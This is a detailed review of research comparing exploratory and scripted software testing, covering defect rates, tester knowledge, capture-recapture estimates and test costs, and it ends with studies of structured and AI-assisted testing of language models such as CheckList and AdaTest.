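Companies often choose exploratory testing to make use of what particular people know. In 2005, Itkonen and Kristian Rautiainen published interviews with one to four people at each of three software companies. All three companies used exploration because it drew on testers' experience and creativity, suited testing from a user's point of view and gave developers quick feedback. Their products' features could also combine in too many ways to cover them all with test cases. At two companies, people explored partly to learn the product for other work, such as customer support and training.

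The interviewees saw a drawback in relying on individuals. They could not find testers with enough experience to act as professional users, although some real users tested as subcontractors. Testers with different backgrounds tested from different viewpoints, which the interviewees considered both a strength and a weakness.

In two of the companies, testers working in sessions found 4.8 and 8.7 defects per hour. The rate in the Helsinki replication was only 1.2, but the products were different, and there is no scripted rate from the companies for comparison. Itkonen does not treat the figures as conclusive. He is also sceptical of the argument about combinations, because exploration offers no special technique for them. It may just make them easier to ignore, since no written list shows how much remains untested.

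Itkonen, Mäntylä and Joonas Iivonen later analysed 4,923 defect reports from three companies to see who had filed them. Specialised testers had filed 10 per cent, developers and managers 17 per cent each, and customers 18 per cent. One company had no specialised testers, and at the other two their shares were 22 and 6 per cent. Many of the people who found defects at these companies therefore had jobs other than testing. The counts do not show who tests best, because they leave out the hours each group spent, and customers may find defects simply by using the product.

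### What testers know and how they use it

In a study published in 2009, Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius watched 11 practitioners and identified 22 testing practices, of which nine were strategies for a whole session and 13 were techniques for individual tests. Some of the techniques for choosing inputs resembled boundary-value analysis and other textbook methods, but the testers applied them during the session and not very systematically. Other techniques involved comparing results to decide whether they were right. Textbook writers rarely describe these because they assume the test case already gives the expected result.

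*The Role of the Tester's Knowledge in Exploratory Software Testing* (Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2012) examined how testers recognise a failure without a written expected result. The researchers filmed 12 sessions in which eight testers from four organisations did their normal work, and asked the testers to think aloud. To find participants, the researchers had asked managers to recommend high performers.

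The researchers sorted the knowledge that testers used into three categories:

- **Domain knowledge** concerns the subject the software deals with and how customers work. A tester who knows accounting might see that a tax total is wrong.
- **System knowledge** concerns the product itself, including how its features affect each other and how it has failed before.
- **General software knowledge** is enough to recognise a crash, an error message or a badly laid-out screen in almost any program.

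Itkonen's dissertation summarises an earlier version of the analysis and gives percentages for the detection difficulty of the failures in each category. The smallest whole numbers that fit these percentages are 20, 41 and 27 failures, or 88 in all.

| Knowledge used | Failures (reconstructed) | Visible at once | One condition | Two | Three | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | 20 | 5% | 75% | 15% | 5% | 0% |
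| System | 41 | 12% | 34% | 37% | 5% | 12% |
| General | 27 | 4% | 44% | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| **All** | 88 | 8% | 45% | 26% | 7% | 14% |

If the reconstruction is right, testers recognised almost half the failures through their knowledge of the system and less than a quarter through domain knowledge. Much of the earlier research emphasised domain knowledge, but it relied mainly on interviews and surveys, where people may mention their knowledge of the customer's business more readily than their familiarity with a product they use all day.

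Four-fifths of the failures that testers recognised through domain knowledge were visible at once or needed only one condition to trigger them. A domain expert with little training in test design could therefore find many of them, and Itkonen recommends exploration as a way to involve such people. He also suggests that less experienced testers could explore effectively, because more than half of all the failures were this easy to trigger. But an inexperienced tester might trigger a failure and not recognise it. The data also don't include failures that the testers in the study missed, which may have been harder to trigger.

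Testers can miss a failure even when their test has exposed it. Itkonen and colleagues cite an experiment by Basili and Selby in which people recognised only 70 per cent of the failures they could have observed. They also describe a study by Galletta and colleagues on finding errors in spreadsheets. Accounting experts did better than accounting novices, and spreadsheet experts better than spreadsheet novices, but people with both kinds of expertise did far better than anyone else.

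Poon and colleagues compared how well experienced and inexperienced testers identified what to cover in test cases. The experienced testers made fewer mistakes overall but more of certain kinds, and their advantage was smaller with more complex software.

The testers in the video study also used their knowledge to choose tests, such as by targeting a weakness that had caused trouble for a customer. However, about 20 per cent of the failures were "windfalls", the researchers' term for failures that appeared outside the area the tester was examining. The researchers think testers' use of their knowledge helps explain why exploration is effective. That is plausible, but they did not watch the same people follow scripts, and a knowledgeable tester might notice some of the same failures while running a test case.

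### A second person or a second technique

The earlier experiment in Ulm left it unclear whether different techniques find different defects or whether any two people would do so. Murray Wood and colleagues published data in 1997 that help to separate the two explanations. Mäntylä and Itkonen (2012), in *More Testers*, report the average share of defects that testers found alone and in pairs:

| Testers | Share of defects found |
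|---|---|
| One tester | 56.5% |
| Two testers using the same technique | 72.1% |
| Two testers using different techniques | 74.8% |
| Any two testers | 73.0% |

Adding a second person with the same technique raised the share by 15.6 percentage points. Giving that person a different technique added another 2.7 points. So most of the benefit people attribute to combining techniques came from adding a second tester.

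Other experiments had similar results. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite a 2004 review in which Juristo and colleagues examined 25 years of experiments on testing techniques and concluded that combining people finds more faults than combining techniques. In 2012, Juristo and colleagues reported eight experiments with students on two testing techniques and a method of reading code. Different people using the same technique found more faults than a single person using different techniques. This comparison matters because Wood's figures do not include one person working twice.

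Mäntylä and Itkonen offer some reasons why a second person helps. People tend to choose tests that confirm what they already expect. One study they cite found four times as many of these tests as tests that could prove the tester wrong. Someone else may expect something different. People also overlook things while concentrating on a task, and a second person may notice them. In a well-known experiment, viewers counted how often players in a video threw a ball, and more than half failed to notice a gorilla.

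Technique may matter more once a group is large. Biffl and Halling studied people who inspected software documents. For groups of five or more, mixing reading methods helped more than adding another inspector, though the difference was significant only for groups of eight or more, and only at the 10 per cent level. For groups of fewer than five, adding another inspector helped more. Once several people have looked for the same things in the same way, one more person doing so will probably find little.

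### Why each extra tester finds less

If all defects are equally easy to find and testers work independently, each with a probability p of finding a given defect, the probability that all n testers miss it is (1 − p)^n. The group should therefore find a share of 1 − (1 − p)^n of the defects.

In Wood's study, the average tester found 56.5 per cent of the defects. Pairs found 73 per cent, less than the 81 per cent (1 − 0.435²) expected from two independent testers, because their finds overlapped more than they would have by chance.

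The Helsinki replication allows a stronger test. The two sets of functions had 48 known defects, or about 24 each if they were evenly divided. Students doing exploratory testing found an average of 5.47 defects each, so p, the share of a set's defects that one student found, was about 0.228.

| Exploring students | Predicted share found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 92% |
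| 25 | 99.8% |

All the exploring students together found 40 of the 48 defects, or 83 per cent. With about 25 students exploring each set, they should have found practically all of them.

Some defects must have been much harder to find than others. Suppose a student has a 33 per cent chance of finding each of 16 easy defects and a 3 per cent chance of finding each of eight hard ones. One student will find about 5.5 of the 24 on average (16 × 0.33 + 8 × 0.03), much as in the experiment. Twenty-five students will almost certainly find all the easy defects, but there is a 47 per cent chance (0.97^25) that they will all miss any given hard one. The group will find about 20 of the 24, or 84 per cent. These percentages are only an illustration, because many other mixes of easy and hard defects would also fit.

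Differences in skill do not explain the shortfall. If one tester finds 10 per cent of equally easy defects and another finds 36 per cent, their average is 23 per cent. Together they should find 1 − 0.90 × 0.64, or 42.4 per cent, slightly more than the 40.7 per cent expected from two testers who each find 23 per cent.

The same pattern appears in usability research, where people look for features that make a program hard to use. *GUI testing of Android applications*, by Di Martino, Fasolino and colleagues, reviews two such studies. Sears and colleagues found that increasing the group from two people to five raised the share of problems found from 41 to 61 per cent. In research by Nielsen and colleagues, five students found 50 per cent of the problems and 14 students found 75 per cent. In both studies, the formula overestimates the larger group's result if p is calculated from the smaller group's.

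| Study | Smaller group | Larger group | Formula's prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | 1 tester, 56.5% | 2 testers | 81% | 73% |
| Sears and colleagues | 2 people, 41% | 5 people | 73% | 61% |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 5 students, 50% | 14 students | 86% | 75% |
| Helsinki replication | 1 student, 23% | about 25 students | 99.8% | 83% |

A defect that is hard for one group to find may be easier for people with different knowledge. The Helsinki students had attended the same lectures and received the same instructions, so they probably missed some of the same defects. Adding more students from the same course would uncover the remaining defects slowly, but someone who knew jEdit's code might find one quickly.

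### Estimating how many defects remain

The Helsinki researchers had a list of known defects. A company does not know how many defects its product contains, but it can estimate the total from the overlap between two independent searches. This method is called capture-recapture, after the way biologists estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later check what share of a new catch is marked.

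In the replication, exploration found 40 different defects and test cases found 44. Together they found 46, so 40 + 44 − 46 = 38 defects turned up with both. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Exploration found 38 of the 44 defects that test cases found, or 86 per cent.
2. If exploration found the same share of all defects, its 40 finds are 86 per cent of the total.
3. The total is therefore 40 × 44 / 38, or about 46.

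The researchers knew of 48 defects, so the estimate was close but slightly low. Going by the estimate, the students had found every defect, but they had missed at least two. Even 48 may be too few, since it includes only known defects.

The estimate tends to be low because some defects are easy for everyone to find. Both searches find them, and the larger overlap makes each search look more complete than it is. In the invented mixture, combining both sets of functions gives 32 easy defects and 16 hard ones. Each of two groups of 25 finds all the easy defects and about eight of the hard ones, or about 40 in total. Only about four of the hard defects appear on both lists, so the overlap is about 36 and the estimate is 40 × 40 / 36, or about 44 instead of 48.

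With only two testers, the error can be much larger. In one set of 24 defects from the same mixture, each tester finds about 5.5, and the two have only 1.75 in common on average. The resulting estimate is about 17, which roughly accounts for the 16 easy defects but leaves out almost all of the hard ones. A manager who stopped testing after finding 17 would leave several defects in the product.

The method can also give too high an estimate. If one tester tests mainly file saving and another tests mainly search, they will find few of the same defects, even if each has found nearly everything in one area. The overlap measures completeness only if both have tested the whole product. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same defect.

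In the replication, exploring and running test cases mostly led to the same defects for groups this large. Exploration found only two defects that test cases missed, and test cases found six that exploration missed. Chance could easily produce that difference.

### One long session or several short ones

Two testers normally cost twice as much as one, so Wood's figures do not show that a company should hire a second tester instead of giving the first more time. Mäntylä and Itkonen compared groups with individuals who worked about as many hours in total. Their 130 students tested either for a fixed two hours or for as long as they needed. Five students with two hours each found 71 per cent more defects than one student without a time limit, who took 9.9 hours on average.

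The students were probably those from the two Helsinki experiments, which had 79 and 51 participants. The hours also match, since students in the replication tested for an average of 9.93 hours across the two approaches combined. If these are the same students, the comparison leaves out the time they spent writing test cases, which also taught them about the program. Each student spent about seven hours on this in the first experiment and 14 in the replication. Including those hours would raise the total to about 45 hours for the group of five and 24 for the single student. The group would then have used 88 per cent more time to find 71 per cent more defects.

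Dividing the work among several testers makes most sense when they already know the product or can learn it quickly. Every new tester has to learn the basics and finds few defects while doing so. A tester with little time may also never reach a defect that appears only after an hour of use.

Results from document inspections were mixed. In Biffl and Halling's data, one inspector reading for four hours found 18 per cent of the defects, while two reading for two hours each found 16 per cent. With six hours of reading in total, dividing the time between inspectors was slightly better. Mäntylä, Petersen and Pfahl treated the choice as an optimisation problem in *How many individuals to use in a QA task with fixed total effort*. The best number of people depended on the total hours available and on how the chance of finding each defect changed with time.

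Adding testers also produces more duplicate reports. In the replication, the students doing exploratory testing made 281 valid finds, but these covered only 40 different defects. They also filed about 94 false reports, so only about 11 per cent of the roughly 375 reports identified a new defect.

Mäntylä and Itkonen propose weighing these drawbacks with the F-score, a measure from research on search engines. It combines effectiveness, here the share of defects found, with validity, the share of reports that are useful. The score is 2 × effectiveness × validity / (effectiveness + validity). In the replication, one average student exploring had an effectiveness of 23 per cent and a validity of about 75 per cent, for a score of 0.35. All the exploring students together had an effectiveness of 83 per cent but a validity of 11 per cent if duplicates count as useless, for a score of 0.19.

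The F-score is a poor basis for preferring one student to 25, because it gives equal weight to missing defects and reading useless reports. A missed defect that loses a customer's data does far more harm than a few minutes spent on a duplicate. Mäntylä and Itkonen add that the right number of testers depends on how well a company handles duplicates. If software can group similar reports automatically, the company can use more testers.

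### Groups of testers on Android apps

Companies can now hire many testers for a short time through online services. According to Di Martino and colleagues, data from a Chinese service showed that more than 30 per cent of the money spent on additional testers uncovered no new defects. Their own research concerns tools that record what testers do as they explore an app and replay it later, so a group of explorers can also produce regression tests.

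Twenty master's students in Naples explored four open-source Android apps with such a tool. They first explored each app without any information about it, then continued with access to its code and a record of which parts their tests had already run. This second stage takes longer and requires programming skills, so a manager with a fixed budget has to choose between more testers without this information and fewer with it.

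The researchers measured code coverage, the share of the program that the tests ran. Together, the 20 students easily reached the maximum possible coverage, but individual students differed considerably, so one chosen at random could have produced a much weaker set of tests. However, the apps were simple, and full coverage does not mean testers have found every defect.

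## Why the comparisons reach different results

Across the comparisons, exploratory testing ranged from finding about 40 per cent fewer defects per hour than scripted testing to finding six times as many. Most of that variation depends on whether the researchers counted the hours spent writing the test cases.

### Which hours the researchers counted

| Comparison | Testers | Software | Scripted hours counted | Result for exploration |
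|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, first experiment | 79 students | jEdit | Running only | 1.1 times as many defects per hour |
| Same data | | | Writing and running | 6.3 times as many |
| Helsinki, replication | 51 students | jEdit | Running only | 1.05 times as many |
| Same data | | | Writing and running | 3.8 times as many |
| Equal total time, 2014 | 46 students, 24 practitioners | jEdit | Writing and running | 4.6 times as many |
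| Wrocław | 30 professionals | Two smart-TV products, one phone-checking program | Running only | 0.6 times as many |
| Motorola | 1 tester | Two phone features | Preparing, running and analysing | One trivial defect against none, in 16% less time |
| Ulm | 6 students | Models of six systems, such as a lift | Planning and running | Similar share of defects for less effort |

The Helsinki experiments appear twice because their data allow calculations with and without the time spent writing test cases. The students did the same testing in both calculations, so the extra hours account for the entire change. In the replication, writing raised the scripted hours per student from 5.35 to 19.47, a factor of 3.6, and the lead grew from 1.05 to 3.8. In the first experiment, it raised them from 1.5 to 8.5, a factor of 5.7, and the lead grew from 1.1 to 6.3. Afzal and colleagues, who had their scripted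 testers write test cases within the session, also consider writing time a plausible reason why their result differed so much from that of the first Helsinki experiment.

Counting every hour of writing probably overstates exploration's lead, because the Helsinki students also learned the editor while they wrote. If 5 of the 14.12 hours in the replication went into learning that an explorer would also need, exploration would take 9.58 hours instead of 4.58, and its lead would fall from 3.8 to 1.8. The 5 hours is a guess, but the lead clearly depends on it.

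The writing time per tester also depends on how many testers use the test cases. In Wrocław, testers found 3.7 defects in 15 minutes with test cases and 2.3 by exploring. At the exploratory rate, finding 3.7 defects would take about 24 minutes, so the test cases keep their advantage only if writing them takes less than nine minutes per tester. Ten testers ran each list of test cases, so the limit for writing a list was about 90 minutes, compared with nine if only one tester had run it.

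The choice of which hours to count cannot explain why test cases did much better than exploration in Wrocław but only about equally well in Helsinki, since both figures leave out the time spent writing the test cases. One possible reason is that the students knew their software better. Itkonen and Mäntylä think that knowing the software helps exploration more than scripted testing, because people who know it need less written guidance. But the order of the sessions in Wrocław, or the shortening of the lists, could also explain the difference. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same testers both familiar and unfamiliar software.

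### The cost of repeated testing

Every experiment in the table covered a single round of testing, although a company that writes test cases usually expects to run them many times. The hours from the Helsinki replication give a rough idea of what happens over r rounds:

- **Test cases:** 14.12 + 5.35r hours, because the writing happens once and the running happens every time.
- **Exploration:** 4.58r hours.

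After r rounds, scripted testing has taken 14.12 + 0.77r hours more than exploration. This gap grows with every round, so scripted testing never becomes the faster method as long as people run the test cases by hand at this speed. If running the test cases took no time, scripted testing would stay at 14.12 hours. Exploration, at 4.58 hours a round, would pass that total after 14.12 / 4.58 = 3.08 rounds, so scripted testing would take less time overall from the fourth round.

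| Hours after | Test cases run by hand | Exploration | Test cases that cost nothing to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | 19.47 | 4.58 | 14.12 |
| 2 rounds | 24.82 | 9.16 | 14.12 |
| 3 rounds | 30.17 | 13.74 | 14.12 |
| 4 rounds | 35.52 | 18.32 | 14.12 |
| 10 rounds | 67.62 | 45.80 | 14.12 |

The result for hand-run test cases depends on a small difference in running time, 5.35 hours against 4.58, and the students recorded these times themselves. A tester who already knows a set of test cases may run them faster. If practice cut the running time to 3 hours in every round, test cases would take less total time than exploring from the ninth round. At Motorola, where repeating the generated tests took a third as long as exploring again, the generated tests already took less total time by the second round.

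Running the test cases takes no tester time only if somebody automates them, which also takes time. Suppose, with invented figures, that automation takes 20 hours and each round needs one hour of repairs to the scripts. The break-even point is then (14.12 + 20) / (4.58 − 1) = 9.5, so the automated tests save time overall from the tenth round instead of the fourth. Practitioners interviewed by Ghazi and colleagues described the need for such repairs. They said that a change to the product is more likely to affect a detailed test case, whose steps somebody then has to update. A program that writes the test cases would lower the 14.12 hours instead.

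The calculation also treats a round of scripted testing as equal to a round of exploratory testing, although they differ in what they can find. Repeating a scripted test case mostly catches regressions rather than new defects. An exploratory tester who returns to a feature can try something new, but might not repeat the one test that would have exposed a regression. After ten rounds, the company has checked the same behaviour ten times if it used scripts, or made up to ten different searches if its testers explored.

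Bolton, writing on DevelopSense, raised a related objection to the first Helsinki experiment. He described exploration as a series of visits to the same area, in which early "reconnaissance" sessions give the tester ideas for deeper ones, and in the last sessions she repeats some tests, varies others and invents new ones. The students had only one session per feature, so they could not work this way. If Bolton is right, single-round experiments underestimate exploration. But they also leave out the later rounds, in which reusing test cases makes up for the time spent writing them, and nobody has measured which omission affects the results more.

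### Does exploration do better when time is short?

Itkonen and Mäntylä hypothesize a second reason for the conflicting results, that exploration is more effective under severe time limits, while test cases need enough time to be effective. This would explain the reversal between the two Helsinki experiments.

They find further support in the replication, where time spent running test cases correlated with defects found but time spent exploring did not. A rough calculation that treats the two sets of results as independent suggests that chance would produce a gap this wide between the correlations only about 3 per cent of the time. The gap is probably real, but it may exist because the testers who spent longer exploring were less skilled.

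The evidence from outside software testing comes from accounting, where an auditor may follow a structured programme of checks or rely more on judgement. McDaniel (1990), in *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance*, reported an experiment with 179 professional auditors. According to Itkonen and Mäntylä's summary, the benefits of structured procedures, which they regard as the counterpart of test cases, diminished as time pressure increased.

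The comparison is reasonable, since the auditors worked through prepared checks, much as a tester runs existing test cases. But even if structure loses some of its benefit under pressure, it may still be better than no structure. Later accounting research also makes it risky to generalise from one experiment. Pietsch and Messier (2017) note that time pressure can improve or worsen people's judgements, depending on how strong it is, who is working and what the task is. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness*, a field experiment with 63 public accountants, found that the effect of pressure depended on how complex the task was. Exploring a text editor and auditing a company's accounts may differ in complexity.

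The students' ratings give mixed evidence on whether a lack of time hurts test cases more than exploration. If it does, the ratings for test cases should have risen more in the experiment without a time limit. Ratings of coverage fit this, with an effect size of 0.34 for test cases and 0.18 for exploration. But ratings of usefulness for finding defects rose much more for exploration (0.58) than for test cases (0.13, not significant). Neither comparison deserves much weight, because these students were poor judges of which approach had found more defects.

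The Wrocław comparison is the clearest evidence against the hypothesis. Its sessions were the shortest, at 15 minutes, yet testers using test cases found 60 per cent more defects than those testing exploratively. Itkonen and Mäntylä also cite Våga and Amland's two-day test of a web publishing system, but nobody in that test used test cases, so it can't show which approach works better.

Whether the test cases already exist explains much of this conflict. If testers have to write them during a short session, exploration does much better, as in the experiment by Afzal and colleagues. If the test cases are ready, the evidence is divided. Exploration did slightly better in the first Helsinki experiment, but test cases did much better in Wrocław. An experiment could settle the question by giving everyone the same features and ready-made test cases, then randomly assigning both the approach and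 the time limit.

### What test cases provide besides defects

Even if exploration finds more defects per hour, a company may have good reasons to pay for test cases. Itkonen and Mäntylä mention accountability, repeatability, coverage tracking and contracts. They expect these benefits to grow with the size of the organisation, the number of regression rounds and the need for formal certification.

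Suppose a hospital buys a patient monitor on condition that its alarm sounds within ten seconds of a dangerous reading. The manufacturer can link that requirement to a numbered test case and show the hospital who ran it, on which version and with what result. If the next version fails, a developer can follow the same steps and see the same failure. An exploratory tester may have tested the alarm far more thoroughly, but the hospital cannot tell from "90 minutes on alarms, no problems found" whether she timed it.

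One practitioner who spoke to Ghazi and colleagues said it was easier to miss legal requirements without detailed tests. Another had to compare the performance of successive versions of a device's built-in software, which only makes sense if the tests stay the same. But test cases do not guarantee conformance, and one participant warned that testers who just follow the steps may miss the criteria for approval.

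Large organisations also have to coordinate their testers. Itkonen and Mäntylä cite research by Engström and Runeson that found redundant manual regression testing in a family of related products. Because the redundant work consisted of test cases, this supports the case for management more than the case for scripts. Someone has to review a list of test cases to notice the duplication. Across both experiments, the Helsinki students rated test cases as slightly more useful than the charter for guiding and structuring their work (p=0.017).

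Advocates of exploration can reply that session reports already meet part of this need, as they did for the auditors at Maquet Critical Care. A charter can also list the requirements to examine. For the patient monitor, it could include an instruction to time the alarm and record the result.

Testing is harder to repeat this way, because a report like the one on MapMaker's View menu contains no steps. In the first Helsinki experiment, students mentioned few difficulties in reproducing failures they had found by exploring, although practitioners often call poor repeatability a serious weakness. Students in the replication did mention repeatability as a problem. Reproducing one failure is also easier than repeating a whole session, because most of a session reveals nothing and so leaves few notes.

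Software that records the session could narrow the gap, and Ghazi and colleagues point to research on deriving repeatable steps from recordings. A recording shows what the tester did, but somebody must still decide which results were correct before it can serve as a regression test. Each such addition also takes up some of the time that exploration saved.

Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest looking for a form of documentation between detailed test cases and free exploration. Ghazi and colleagues also recommend combining the two approaches, and cite a literature review that found one was often strong where the other was weak. A company could write test cases for contractual requirements and for functions that often break, and use exploratory testing for the rest.

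### Limits the experiments share

Of the 237 testers in the table, 182 were students. The rest included professionals with over ten years' experience, but nobody compared the approaches using only expert explorers and expert test designers. The Helsinki course awarded points for the number of defects found, which Itkonen and Mäntylä acknowledge may have affected how many duplicate and false reports the students filed.

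Three of the six comparisons used jEdit, with largely the same defects, and Itkonen took part in all three, so their results are not fully independent. If this editor's defects suit one approach, all three experiments will favour it. Itkonen and Mäntylä found in both of their experiments that the choice of approach mattered more for one set of functions than for the other, so the particular defects do seem to affect the results.

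jEdit was a realistic choice by the standards of the field. Afzal and colleagues cite a survey of controlled experiments in software engineering in which 75 per cent of the programs were student projects or software made for the experiment. The editor has more than 80,000 lines of code, but participants tested only a few of its functions. Afzal and colleagues expect exploration to be more laborious on large, complex systems because testers will find it harder to tell whether a result is correct. Test designers would face the same difficulty when writing expected results. Itkonen and Mäntylä warn against applying their findings to software without an ordinary screen interface, such as the program that controls a car's brakes.

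The editor also had many defects. Its search and replace feature had 6.2 per thousand lines of code. Itkonen and Mäntylä compare this with 0.8 to 6.0 in software delivered by one group of 61 projects, and with 7.5 for high-quality software in another group of 161. The editor's figure is within the normal range, but it includes seeded defects. If half of the defects were seeded, as they were across the replication, the rate without them was only about 3 per thousand lines.

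None of the experiments therefore shows which approach is better at finding rare defects, and a direct test would need very many people. In the replication, researchers would have needed about 140 students for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.59 defects per student. If the program had a tenth as many defects, the difference would shrink to about 0.06. The random variation would shrink only by a factor of about three, so the experiment would need roughly 1,400 students.

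Itkonen and Mäntylä suggest exploring first to remove most of the defects, then using more rigorous methods for the last few, which they expect to take far more effort each. The advice is plausible, but the experiments cannot support the part about the last few defects, because the students in Helsinki stopped testing while the editor still had many defects that most of them had not found.

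## Language models tested with and without a prepared structure

In the jEdit experiments, both the students who explored and those who wrote test cases knew which functions they had to test. Someone testing a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to interpret or produce language, has no list of functions to test. She can type any sentence, and no menus show what the model should be able to do. Starting in 2020, researchers adapted software testing methods to this problem, and several measured how much a prepared structure helped testers.

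### CheckList's grid

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which arranges tests in a grid. Each row is a capability, such as coping with typing errors, recognising names or understanding negation. The researchers suggest ten capabilities and expect testers to add others that matter for their task.

The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple sentences with a known answer. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output one way, or at least not the other way. Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service, which rates texts as positive, negative or neutral, looked like this in 2019, with the share of cases the service got wrong:

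| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | "I like this seat" should be positive (15.0%) | Replace one neutral word with another (16.2%) | Add "You are lame"; the rating should not become more positive (34.6%) |
| Names | Simple sentences with names (0.0%) | Change "Cuba" to "Canada" (20.8%) | – |
| Negation | "I didn't love the food" should be negative (76.4%) | – | – |

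The second and third types make the oracle problem easier. A tester may be unsure how positive a tweet about flying to Cuba is, but she knows that the answer should stay the same if "Cuba" is changed to "Canada". Software engineers had already used such comparisons, called metamorphic tests, for programs whose correct output is hard to work out.

Newer systems have replaced the models in the study, so the failure rates are out of date, but the way people tested the models is still informative.

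### What people found with a list of capabilities

Ribeiro and colleagues asked 18 people with some training in language processing to test a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. The participants had two hours, including the instructions, so they wrote only minimum functionality tests. All of them were to write tests for different capabilities of the model, but only two of the three groups received descriptions of the capabilities in the grid. One of those two also received a tool for turning a sentence into a template and filling its gaps with many different words.

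| Average per person (6 in each group) | No help | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Sentences or question pairs per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs found | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Preparation made little difference to the number of defects found in Helsinki, but it nearly tripled the number of bugs found in the CheckList study. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because all three groups in the CheckList study designed their own tests during the session and could see how the model did before writing the next one. The list was a guide to where to look, much like a charter. The Helsinki students knew where to look under either approach, so the CheckList study varied something that the Helsinki experiments had kept the same.

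The group that received only the list is the best check on this explanation. It found 3.3 more bugs per person than the unaided group, and the templates added only another 0.7, so the list accounts for more than four-fifths of the total gain. If the published ± figures are standard deviations, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.4 to 5.2 extra bugs for the list, and from about one fewer to 2.5 more for the templates.

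The number of bugs also rose roughly in step with the number of capabilities tested. The unaided and list groups each found 0.7 bugs per capability, and the template group found 0.8. Unaided participants mostly tested typing errors, vocabulary and synonyms, with a few tests of who does what to whom. None of them tested negation or the order of events. The list seems to have helped mainly by prompting people to test capabilities they would otherwise have missed, since they found about as many bugs per capability as the unaided group.

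However, the list may also have revealed where the model was weak. Ribeiro and colleagues had already tested the same model and found serious failures under almost every heading. For example, one set of tests paired a question about doing something before a certain time with one about doing it after, and the model treated the two as the same question in 98 per cent of pairs. A list of things the model did well would have widened the search just as much but uncovered fewer bugs.

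Bugs are also counted more loosely than in the jEdit experiments. Each test whose failure the participant rated at least 3 out of 5 for severity counts as a bug, so two tests that expose the same weakness count twice. Someone who had written none of the tests re-rated the failures and reached almost the same totals, so it is unlikely that participants with more help simply gave higher ratings.

The list was useful to specialists too. The Microsoft team responsible for a commercial sentiment service spent about five hours with CheckList and thought of roughly 30 tests, about 20 of which the researchers helped them implement. The team found many new bugs, although it had already tested the service extensively and had a benchmark for negation. It also tested for things that were not on the list, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and indirect negation like "I wish it was good". There was no comparison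 group, so the team might also have found bugs in five hours of testing without CheckList.

### A language model proposes, a person chooses

Writing many varied sentences is slow work for a person and easy for a language model. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, built a tool called AdaTest around this division of labour. It works in a loop:

1. The tester chooses a topic and supplies a few tests, each with an input and an expectation. One might be that the sentiment service should not rate "I am a racial minority" as negative.
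2. AdaTest puts several of the topic's tests, normally seven, into a prompt for GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Tests that the model under test failed, or nearly failed, tend to come last, where they influence GPT-3 most.
3. GPT-3 writes new tests in the same style, typically 25 to 150 at a time.
4. AdaTest runs them on the model under test and sorts them by how clearly they fail.
5. The tester reads the first few, rejects the invalid ones and files the rest, if necessary under a new subtopic. She would reject "I am tired of being silenced", for instance, because a negative rating is correct.
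6. The accepted tests go into the next prompt.

One tester began with "This is not good", which the sentiment service rated correctly. After a few rounds, she reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the service rated as positive with 94 per cent confidence. Each result shaped the next test, as in exploratory testing, but GPT-3 generated the new tests for the tester to judge.

Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList by having ten people with a background in machine learning test a sentiment service and an early text generator, GPT-2, for eight minutes per task. The participants found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Most of the gain probably came from no longer having to write the test sentences. It did not come from knowing where to look, because participants started with a topic and four example tests under both conditions.

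CheckList's tests on two of the same topics had shown failure rates of only 4 and 0 per cent for this sentiment service, yet the participants found many failures on those topics. Both results can be correct. If the service fails on 4 per cent of sentences, a batch of 100 suggestions will contain about four failures, and AdaTest puts those at the top of the list, so a determined tester can find failures within minutes.

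A second experiment involved 24 people without technical training, half of them progressive and half conservative. They looked for acceptable political comments that an automated moderator scored as toxic. For each topic, they typed their own comments for five minutes and then used AdaTest for ten. They found about ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, but it always came second, so they had already had some practice. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would still leave AdaTest about four times as fast.

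The participants tested comments from both political sides, and independent raters accepted their tests twice as often when they wrote for their own side. AdaTest could supply sentences on any subject, but testers still needed to know which ones a person on that side would consider reasonable.

Prepared tests can also leave gaps their designers miss. One company had used CheckList on a model that picks out tasks in emails and meeting notes. The team had checked that changing a name did not change the model's output, but had not thought of replacing the name with "I". Testing with AdaTest showed that the model treated "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

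### Starting with topics or without them

AdaTest gives the tester little control over what GPT-3 suggests, so Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) extended it in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*. In their version, AdaTest++, the tester can ask for particular kinds of tests in ordinary language, see all her topics as a tree, and mark a result "Not sure" as well as pass or fail.

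It also offers ready-made requests based on the methods of six researchers whom Rastogi and colleagues observed. These experts began with what they already knew about models' weaknesses, then formed hypotheses from the failures they saw. One noticed that a sentiment model rated "My best friend got married, but I wasn't invited" as positive, suspected that it would do the same for any sentence with a cheerful first half and an unhappy ending, and tested that next.

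Six practitioners then used AdaTest++ for 30 minutes each. Three looked for bias in a sentiment service and received 13 topics, such as age and religion. The other three looked for wrong answers from a question-answering program based on GPT-3 and had only two example failures.

| Average per person | Sentiment service, 13 topics supplied | Question answering, no topics supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Failures saved | 27.6 | 19.6 |
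| Passes saved | 24.0 | 21.3 |
| Marked "Not sure" | 1.6 | 6.3 |
| New topics or subtopics created | 3.3 | 5.6 |

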